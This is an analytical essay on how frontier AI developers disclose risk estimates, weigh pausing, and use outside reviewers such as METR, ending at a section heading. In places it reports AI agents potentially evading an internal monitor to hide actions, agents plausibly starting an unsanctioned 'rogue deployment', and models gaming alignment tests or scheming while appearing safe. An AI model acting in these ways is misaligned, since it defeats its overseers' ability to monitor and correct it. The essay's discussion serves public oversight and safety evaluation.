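Amodei now objects to the way people often ask about the probability of disaster. In the essay in which he proposed his five principles for a law, he writes that some people imagine building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability. He thinks this is fundamentally wrong because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, including which safeguards a company puts in place and whether it holds a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks that with the right choices we can make the risks "very small".

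He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but that is an objection only to giving a single number. The risk of an operation also depends on who performs it and how, and surgeons still give the odds for each option. If the risk of AI depends on choices, a developer should publish conditional risk estimates, which state the risk that goes with each choice.

A single number is really an average of these:

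overall risk = the sum, over all possible futures, of (chance of that future × risk in that future)

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave two estimates of risk when a critic pressed him. The exchange appears in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, where Mowshowitz argues with him about whether companies should stop on their own. Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25%. He also thought that a really good plan without a global pause would have at least a 90% chance of working, which leaves a risk of about 10% or less. The two estimates are consistent because the second assumes a much better world than the one he expects.

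Alexander did not say how likely the good plan was. Suppose the chance was one in five. Then the other futures must carry an average risk of about 29%, since 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 28.75% = 25%. Readers who heard only the 10% would think him fairly relaxed, but with all the figures they would see that most of the danger lies in the futures where the good plan doesn't happen, and would ask how to make it happen.

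AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* had already asked for estimates of this kind. It says companies should describe a plausible worst case and state how likely they think it is. They might estimate this overall, on the condition that governments take no major action, and on the condition that the leading developers cannot or will not accept a large "alignment tax", meaning the extra money, time or lost performance needed to make a system safe. The two conditions are well chosen, because a company would have to show how much of its optimism depends on government action or a low alignment tax.

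Amodei's estimate of "very small" risk depends on a condition he leaves vague, and people already disagree about what it would take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, infers from the essay that Amodei expects a slowdown within the United States to be enough, though Amodei doesn't say this outright. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, thinks very small risk requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. The two may well agree about how dangerous each future is and disagree only about which is safe enough, but nobody can tell without numbers, or at least a list of the choices Amodei considers right.

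The argument for Anthropic's existence also depends on conditional estimates. Amodei writes that the company could lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He says other companies copy good practices more readily from a leader, but admits that a leader also speeds up the whole field. Whether the company does more good than harm depends on the sizes of these two effects, and Anthropic must have some view of them, since it has bet the company on the answer. Cutting the world's risk from 25% to 24% would be a much weaker defence of the company than cutting it from 25% to 5%.

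Conditional estimates can also mislead. A developer could publish the risk assuming excellent safeguards and a cooperative government without saying how likely those conditions are. To avoid this, it should publish that likelihood too.

Hassabis's worry about precision is harder to answer. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, so any figure is a judgement. But a developer can give a range and explain what the people with the highest and lowest estimates disagree about. Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem, since people interpreted Anthropic's "very unlikely" in different ways.

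Companies also have a commercial reason to stay vague. If OpenAI announced a 10% chance that its AGI would kill a billion people while Meta dismissed such warnings as fearmongering, business customers might prefer Meta, and regulators might go after OpenAI. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing their estimates on the same day, if antitrust law lets them coordinate.

So far, candour seems to have done little commercial harm. Anthropic kept growing while its chief executive spoke publicly of a 25% chance of things going very badly. In November 2026, after telling investors of concerns about existential risk, it raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes as the largest initial public offering in history. This doesn't prove that publishing a risk estimate on its own website would do the company no harm, because a grim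 warning in a prospectus protects against lawsuits and investors are used to skimming past such warnings. But there is less reason than before to fear that customers and investors would leave.

### Plans for more than one future

The best-known attempt to plan for different futures is Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), which describes three scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

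In the optimistic scenario, advanced AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through a safety failure, because existing techniques are largely sufficient. The main dangers would be misuse and the social effects of automation and shifting power. Anthropic's work would matter less, and would mostly help AI's benefits arrive sooner.

In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the dangers, develop safe ways to train powerful systems, and share those methods with others.

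In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control systems more capable than themselves, so nobody should build them. Anthropic would gather evidence that safety techniques do not work and warn others. If the situation were slightly less bad, it might argue for halting progress while safety research caught up.

Anthropic deserves credit for describing a scenario in which its job would be to campaign against its own product. Critics usually object that it gave no test for telling which scenario is real and no point at which it would halt. The scenarios differ in how hard it is to make AI safe, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that it should assume it may be in a bad scenario until it has good evidence otherwise.

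This makes the missing test more serious. One would expect a new model to pass every alignment test in the optimistic scenario, where it is safe, but also in the pessimistic scenario if it had learned to recognise tests. To distinguish between the scenarios, the company needs to name in advance a result that it expects in only one of them. It could, for example, secretly train a model to deceive, ask a separate team to find the deception, and commit to assuming the pessimistic scenario if the team failed.

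Anthropic, whose motto was "show, don't tell", also argued that convincing evidence about the dangers of large models would have to come from working with large models. That may be true, but a company that must build a dangerous model to prove it is dangerous will always think it is too early to stop.

The gap has not closed since. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise is clear, but he would first have to notice that he should change his mind, and he runs a company that depends on his not changing it. The scenarios in the current safety policy concern Anthropic's rivals, not whether AI can be built safely, so they don't help.

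AI Lab Watch proposes "if-then" planning as an alternative, in which the company decides how it will respond to a warning sign before the sign appears. For instance, if it catches a model scheming (acting safe while working to gain power), it tells everyone and either pauses deployment or disables the riskier uses. This approach helps politically because people who expect warning signs and people who don't can both accept the plan, since the second group thinks the restrictions will never take effect.

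AI Lab Watch also wants a plan for what happens after a company succeeds. It rejects the plan of perfectly solving AI safety and then handing everything to a democratic process, because the solution would probably take years and somebody else would build superintelligence in the meantime. The best plan it has heard is to build AI systems trustworthy enough for people to defer to, assume that this takes five to ten years after AGI, and persuade the US government to prevent anyone from building something far more powerful during that time. Many readers will doubt that a government would do this for a decade, but they can raise that objection only because the plan specifies the government and the number of years. AI Lab Watch would let a company keep its plan private if publishing it would have serious drawbacks or would undermine the plan. This is a large exception, and it raises the question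 of who else should see the plan.

*Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* mainly calls for preparations for a pause. It says executives should repeat in most of their interviews, and in nearly all of their testimony to governments, that they don't know how to build superintelligence safely, and that all companies will have to stop frontier development if this is still true when superintelligence is close. The company should tell each new employee that the default plan is to pause at some point, and that the employee's shares might then collapse. People who understand the technology and own no shares should make the decision about pausing. Until then, the company should keep publishing its current thinking about which capabilities would be dangerous, with a margin of error, and make clear that these statements do not bind it.

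That last suggestion might appeal to a legal department, since a statement of current thinking is not a promise.

In a comment under *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, the author explains that these are minimum conditions. He thinks a company racing to build AGI does wrong by default, and that meeting most of the conditions doesn't make it mostly acceptable, just as stealing a million dollars is better than stealing a billion but still a crime. That standard seems too strict for disclosure, where half an explanation can be worth something to its readers.

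Another commenter suggested that a company that pauses should be able to put more than half of its computing power into safety and move more than half of its capabilities researchers onto meaningful safety projects. As it approaches its criteria for a pause, it should already devote more than 10% to safety and plan for the pause every day, because jumping from 2% to 50% would be chaotic and wasteful. The commenter also wants assurance that these researchers won't continue their old work in ways that avoid training a frontier model, or leave for a startup that does the same work.

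The author agrees that the pause must be real but doesn't require these particular measures, since people inside the company will know far more when the time comes. A third participant thinks a frontier developer is the wrong place for this research in any case, because its staff's habits, business deals and attachment to powerful AI would push them to resume. Nobody in the exchange offers evidence for any of the percentages. Still, a company that says it is ready to pause should have its own, because otherwise several thousand people will spend the pause preparing to resume.

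### Whether leaders would want everyone to stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely.

The first reason applies only to a pause that not everyone joins, and it would no longer apply if China stopped as well. The other two would still apply if every developer in the world stopped at the same time. So a reader can't tell whether Amodei regrets that a universal pause is unachievable or would reject one.

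Mowshowitz, taking up what he describes as a request from Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether he thinks an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei thinks it would be bad even then, Mowshowitz wants him to say so and base his argument on the other two reasons.

Alexander has publicly supported a closely related demand. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* announced a protest outside the offices of major AI companies on 21 March 2026, where protesters wanted each company to commit to stopping AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. Alexander called this reasonable, but thought it so unlikely to happen that the protest would do more to raise awareness than to bring about a pause. He wrote that Hassabis had already informally agreed to something like it in principle, and that Anthropic had expressed interest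 but made no explicit commitment in its new safety policy. In *Open Thread 427* he complained that the real debate had mostly failed to get past people "falsely claiming that a pause has to be unilateral".

The question is useful because the two answers lead to different arguments. If a leader would welcome a universal pause, he believes the obstacle is coordination, and the public can ask what he has done to remove it. If he would refuse one, he can no longer give the race as his reason for building. He has to defend the claim that going ahead is better for the world than stopping, even if every rival stopped too.

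A company can answer by stating a preference, which demands less of it than a promise and avoids two complaints about pledges. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* deliberately leaves out a pledge to stop now if all the other leading companies agree, on the grounds that further models have scientific value and so the right place to stop is a matter of judgement. Others consider such pledges too easy to make. In June 2026 *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, described Anthropic's first conditional promise to slow down as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would never agree.

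Public statements so far mostly leave the question unanswered. In the letter quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow the frontier of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter. People could sign it without thinking that anyone should ever use those tools, which helps explain the number of signatures. Altman came closer to an answer in September when, according to ynet, he wrote that his company is not talking about stopping when it talks about pace.

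A useful answer can be specific. *We're not ready* considers a law that would ban US training runs that use more computing power than the best current models did, until someone found a convincing scientific way to limit the risks. It says this would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without any sign of progress on international enforcement. Readers can therefore see which kind of pause it favours and how it judges a weaker one.

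### One page for one training run

Anyone who asks a developer to publish all of this should be able to show what it would look like. The decision to start a training run is a good example, because stopping at that point would still cost the company little. According to ynet, Altman says OpenAI now prepares a safety case before any run likely to raise capabilities substantially, explaining why the run can go ahead and what monitoring it needs. The page below covers four options, including the one a safety case covers, which is going ahead.

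At the top of the page, the company would name the planned model and start date. Publishing the date would let outsiders verify a later claim of delay, which they could not do in Anthropic's case. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so nobody outside can confirm that it moved. If Anthropic had published such a page in October, the public could have checked. The company would also define the catastrophe it has in mind and the period its estimates cover, and keep both the same in every row.

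The risk column should contain the risk to the whole world under each option, with the part that comes from the company's own systems shown separately. Readers could then subtract one row from another to get the marginal risk.

The company would also have to describe each option fairly. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a limited way of stopping alone, in which the company defines the pause in its own terms, moves people to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. Stopping alone therefore need not mean closing the business and waiting for rivals to win. The option in the last row depends on others agreeing. Until they do, the company must still be doing one of the first three things, and it should say which.

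Anthropic's actual delay shows how much a company can already disclose about a single row. UA.News reports that the company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time, and that it will extend the delay if its progress on security is unsatisfactory by January. The page would require more detail, such as what "unsatisfactory" means and why the company chose six weeks over six months.

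The column for disagreement might be the hardest to fill in honestly, since an employee who thinks the run should not start may not want the chief executive to know. A company could collect the estimates anonymously and publish the range. The cells describe what belongs in them without giving numbers, because the numbers are a separate problem.

| Option | Estimated risk | Main assumptions | Benefits lost | Internal disagreement | What would change the choice |
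|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed on the planned date | Risk to the world, and the company's own part of it | Protections will hold for a model stronger than any the company has tested; nobody steals the weights | Safety work that more time would have allowed | Range of estimates among decision-makers and safety staff; the main objections to starting | A named test fails, or a named protection isn't ready |
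| Delay for a stated time | The same two figures, allowing for the work done during the delay | The extra weeks go into work that lowers the risk; a careless rival doesn't take the lead | Later medicines, science and products; the company's lost revenue, listed separately | Who thinks the delay too short, and who thinks it pointless | The work finishes early or misses its deadline |
| Stop alone, with a date for review | The same two figures, with rivals continuing and with some rivals following | How rivals and governments react; what staff and computing power do meanwhile | Research that needs frontier models; influence on other companies; products | Who would stop now, and who would not stop alone under any conditions | No rival follows by the review date, or new evidence raises or lowers the danger |
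| Stop if others do | The same two figures if everyone stops, and the chance that enough of them agree | Which companies and countries must join; how each can check the others | The benefits of stronger models, for everyone, while the stop lasts | Whether the leaders would want this even if everyone joined | Somebody cheats, or researchers find a convincing way to limit the risk |

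## The view that sensitive reasoning should go to independent reviewers

A company that honestly disclosed its risk estimates and the alternatives it considered would publish some information it has good reason to keep private. If it wrote that a named protection wasn't ready, for example, thieves would learn which weakness to target. Some developers therefore want to publish less than their critics ask for and show the rest to independent reviewers who can judge it in private.

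### Reasons for publishing less

Few people dispute that some details would help attackers. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested the system that monitors AI agents inside OpenAI. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Describing the flaw publicly at the time would have been reckless, but that reason for secrecy ends once the company fixes it. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood haven't verified this. The public now knows roughly what they found. Security justifies delaying publication of such details, but it is a poor reason to withhold a probability or a list of rejected options, which would rarely help an attacker.

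Trade secrets are a harder case, because publishing them might make the world more dangerous as well as costing the company money. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from an outside study of how fast its models are improving. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and that sharing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a serious concern for anyone who fears a race. It is also a convenient argument for the company, since almost any valuable secret about training would help a rival go faster, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. McCandlish accepts that the removals make the study harder to check. The best reply is that the public mainly needs to know how fast the company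 is moving and how dangerous it thinks that is, and a company can disclose both without explaining how to train a model.

A survey at Anthropic illustrates Hassabis's worry about false precision. In February 2026 the company judged the risk from automated research mainly by surveying 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50%". Sixteen such answers could not support a figure like 2%, and readers would probably trust such a figure more than they should.

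But words can be falsely precise too. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Readers would have learned more if Anthropic had published the estimate with its uncertainty, even though it would have sounded less precise.

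Legal exposure grows when a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has done since November 2026. Suppose it published a one-in-ten chance that a certain filter would fail, released the model anyway, and the filter failed. Victims and shareholders would both quote the estimate in court. Amodei doesn't propose to remove this exposure. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Withholding the estimate is also legally risky, because a court can demand it, and it will look much worse if the company was telling the public something more optimistic at the time. Lawmakers could also give honest estimates some protection, as American securities law already does for certain forecasts that carry proper warnings.

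People also write differently when they expect reporters to read the result. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, Anthropic's staff guessed that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* still listed the figure as a key takeaway. Employees who remember that may answer more guardedly next time, and the company would lose a crude but useful signal. A company can avoid much of this by keeping rough notes private and publishing a considered judgement later, along with the range of views behind it.

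A more general argument is that if a company knows it is careful and will stop when it should, outside scrutiny will seldom improve its decisions but will still take up staff time and reveal secrets. On this view, the more responsible a company seems, the more readily people should accept its word that it thought hard about being more open and decided against it.

Outsiders don't know what a company knows about itself, and a careless company would say the same things as a careful one. If both are equally quiet, the public can't use their silence to tell them apart. A careful company can also be wrong about itself, as Anthropic was during the eleven months when its biological filters were off on the contractor platforms. Openness is difficult, but that may make it more valuable to a careful company, because a rival with something to hide would find it harder to copy.

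### Letting someone else look

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore proposes giving outside evaluators deep access and having them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

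In principle, independent review answers most of the reasons for withholding sensitive reasoning. A reviewer could see the unfixed flaw, the training method and the chief executive's private estimate of the risk, then write that the estimate looks too low. That statement would give governments and employees a good deal of information while revealing very little to attackers and rivals.

Financial audits work in a similar way. Investors rely on the opinion of an auditor who can see company records that they can't. But the auditor checks the accounts against detailed standards that other people wrote. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no comparable standards exist for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to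 undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards while the public has to rely on opaque judgement, so she wants the evidence itself to be public.

Cotra works at METR, though she was writing for herself, and her argument against relying too heavily on people like her colleagues is hard to call self-serving. If she is right, private review can still be useful, but where experts would read the same evidence differently, a single reviewer's verdict hides a disagreement that the public ought to know about.

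### Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic describes outside review of its risk reports as an experiment and promises to work towards making it a regular practice. Section 3.6 of the policy requires a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. Because Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, it could avoid a compulsory review by being slow to reach that conclusion. A model that was dangerous only because it could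 help build biological weapons would not trigger a review.

Version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, partly fills this gap. The Trust can now request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, even if neither condition for a compulsory review holds. Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the Trust regularly. But a review requested this way may be private, so the public might never learn what it found.

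Reviewers need significant experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so Anthropic should not pick a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who carry out the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and their superiors also must not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

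Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. It may withhold only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, and may not withhold something merely because it is sensitive or might leak.

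The reviewer then writes a public report on whether the information was sufficient, how strong the reasoning was, where it disagrees, and what would reduce the risk. The report must also say, without revealing the redacted material, whether the stated reasons for the redactions are good, whether the company has fairly balanced them against society's interest in transparency, and whether any redaction matters to a point on which the reviewer disagrees. This last requirement is especially useful because it tells readers when a disagreement involves information they can't see. Anthropic may not restrict what reviewers publish except to protect confidential information, and reviewers may criticise how the company behaved during the review.

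### The review of the February report

METR began reviewing part of Anthropic's February report on 6 March 2026, before the Trust had its new powers. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It was reassured by its own tests and by months of use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field.

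Most of METR's objections concerned the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic relied on the survey because Opus 4.6 had already done so well on most of its autonomy tests that they revealed little more. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five employees did not at first choose the lowest probability. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

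METR pointed out that following up only with the people who gave worrying answers could bias the result towards reassurance. The survey also opened with a statement to employees that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out. METR didn't find this inappropriate, but thought the opening and the survey's title might tilt answers towards ruling it out. It had a similar worry about a table with questions about capabilities "we don't expect to see". One of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate summary was that fifteen people, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%, which is much less reassuring than the original sentence. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

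METR also rejected Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1%", along with measures that would give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency.

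The review worked fairly well as a substitute for publishing the reasoning. Few outsiders could have found the problems with the survey, because Anthropic hadn't published the questions. But Anthropic had kept a general right to veto publication of the review, so the public learned of the problems only because the company allowed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

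### Embedded evaluators

Reviewers who work inside a company can learn things that it left out of its finished reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI then made a similar promise.

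Comparing evaluators to bank supervisors makes the evaluators' position look more secure than it is. A bank supervisor works for the state, so the bank can't dismiss her if it dislikes her findings. A developer that lets evaluators in under a voluntary promise can end their access.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information, and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* reports that METR may also explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether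 it agrees with the redactions.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has set up three tiers of access. Organisations in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, perform narrow checks and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission.

OpenAI's pilot in July and August offered much less, but it took place before the company made its promise. METR and Redwood sent one researcher each. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose any redactions, according to CNA, though they expected more transparency in future.

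Google and Meta have also given METR access to their most capable internal models, and to some non-public information about how they used them, for the narrower purpose of its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it the same access for that report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. A review of four companies has an advantage over any one company's risk report, because the danger to the world depends on all of them.

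### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR went much deeper into one question at Anthropic, whether AI is already speeding up AI development. It did this work under an earlier arrangement, separate from the embedded team. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time employees worked at the company. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw results for unreleased Anthropic models.

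To measure progress over several years, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. It then compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = growth per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year before October 2025 ≈ 1.9

The 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate of the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8. At the central estimate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

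METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. If the effects of the causes simply add up, AI contributed about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace, and without AI, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times that pace.

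These figures are less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR says that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or the company tunes its models to such tests less than others do. Also, the index covers well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR puts the speed-up at around two but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

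In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the work and isn't confident in that conclusion. Readers can't form their own view, because Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss, and METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

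The result also bears on when section 3.6 applies, since doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR covered the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra read the study and the policy and thought it looked as though Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

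If she is right, Anthropic must now get outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on those models. But Anthropic itself decides whether that requirement applies. McCandlish, who defended the redactions, is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands under the policy.

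### What a careless company could get away with

Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports, but he doesn't know how to specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to. He thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. A report reveals a lot if the company respects the spirit of the exercise, but outsiders can do no more than notice when a company doesn't.

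METR's review of the February report is some evidence against his view. The survey looked like evidence but proved little, and METR noticed this. But Anthropic had given METR the questionnaire and answered more than two dozen questions in connection with an earlier review. A careless company could choose a less demanding reviewer, answer slowly, or limit the review to subjects where it looks good.

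Bot Mutiny reports that even Anthropic narrowed METR's study of the company's pace midway through, dropping a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there is no reason to assume the answer was embarrassing. Still, a company that can remove a question during a review has a great deal of control over the result.

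Reviewers have incentives too. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but only the companies can give it the access it needs, and it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR was right to disclose this. The case is also a reminder that frontier developers often want to hire the people best qualified to examine them.

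Mowshowitz also complains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. As written, the terms Anthropic announced in October look fairly close to its promise, but the embedded team's reports will be a better test of them. Judging by its pilot, OpenAI has more to prove.

However, more access would not have solved the main problem with the study of Anthropic's pace, which was that METR wasn't allowed to share the evidence it saw. For a question this important, the public received only a number, a range and the names of the subjects that were withheld.

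Section 3.6 also doesn't oblige Anthropic to act on a negative verdict. A law like the one Amodei proposes could change that. WPXI reports that he wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to carry out mandatory tests. The comparison with bank supervision would be much more accurate if the state chose the evaluators and a company couldn't dismiss them.

### Whether anyone has seen the alternatives

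None of the completed reviews covered the choice between options. METR's review of the February report covered whether a model could automate research, its later study covered the pace of progress, and the pilot at OpenAI covered monitoring. There is no public sign that any company has shown a reviewer a comparison of releasing a model, keeping it for internal use, delaying it and stopping. The check that Anthropic dropped, on how it divides computing power, might have come closest, because that division shows what a company is willing to give up for safety.

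Perhaps no such comparison exists in writing. Section 3.6 would not reveal one, because its questions for reviewers cover the information, the reasoning, disagreements, redactions and ways to reduce risk. A reviewer could recommend a delay as a way to reduce risk, but doesn't have to ask whether the company considered one.

Anthropic could add one sentence asking the reviewer to report which options the company had considered, whether it had described them fairly, and whether its own estimates favoured the one it chose. Private review would suit this question unusually well. A comparison of the options may depend on a rival's expected release date or on revenue forecasts that a listed company can't casually publish, but the reviewer could keep those details private and still report that the company never considered waiting.

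## The case against pausing alone

Companies seldom publish a comparison of their options, but they have explained at length why they reject stopping while rivals continue. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy around this argument.

### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises:

1. If one developer stops, its rivals will continue.
2. The least careful of them will then set the pace.
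3. The developer that stopped will lose its safety research and its influence.
4. Those losses matter at least as much as the danger that the pause removes.

If all four are true, a lone pause leaves the world no safer.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic asserts the first three and concludes that such a pause "could result in a world that is less safe". It doesn't state the fourth, although the conclusion depends on it. A company that stops at least doesn't add a dangerous model of its own, and the argument holds only if that benefit is small compared with the losses. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads.

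The first premise is plausible for at least some rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he personally believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He declines to name them.

The second premise depends on which company is in second place. If a careless company is a few weeks behind, a careful leader that pauses lets it take the lead. If the second company is just as careful, or the company that pauses wasn't leading, the pace of AI development hardly changes.

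Amodei thinks Anthropic can influence other companies through hiring. Many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds in a footnote that this still works, though less powerfully, when Anthropic isn't the leader. A company that fell behind during a pause would therefore lose only some of its influence. It might even gain influence if pausing impressed the kind of people it wants to hire.

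### From absolute risk to marginal risk

Anyone who accepts this argument has changed the question. Anthropic used to ask whether its own models were safe enough, which is a question about absolute risk. Now it also asks whether the world would be safer if it stopped:

marginal risk of continuing = the world's risk if the company continues − the world's risk if it stops

An absolute standard would require a factory that pours poison into a river to stop once its waste could kill somebody, while a marginal standard would let it continue if factories upstream had already made the water lethal. The owner's reasoning for continuing could be sound, but the people who drink from the river would still want to know why no factory is stopping.

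The marginal standard is partly right, because people care much more about whether a catastrophe happens than about whether the careful company or another one caused it. Under an absolute standard, a developer would also have to stop even if it knew that stopping would make things worse.

But marginal risk is much harder to measure than absolute risk. To judge absolute risk, a company has to understand its own models and protections. To judge marginal risk, it also has to know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are, how well those rivals protect them, and what they would do if it stopped. Outsiders can check even less of this than of the company's own systems. A developer that relies on marginal risk therefore has more to disclose than one that doesn't, beginning with its estimates of the risk if it continues and the risk if it stops.

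### What Anthropic promised in 2023

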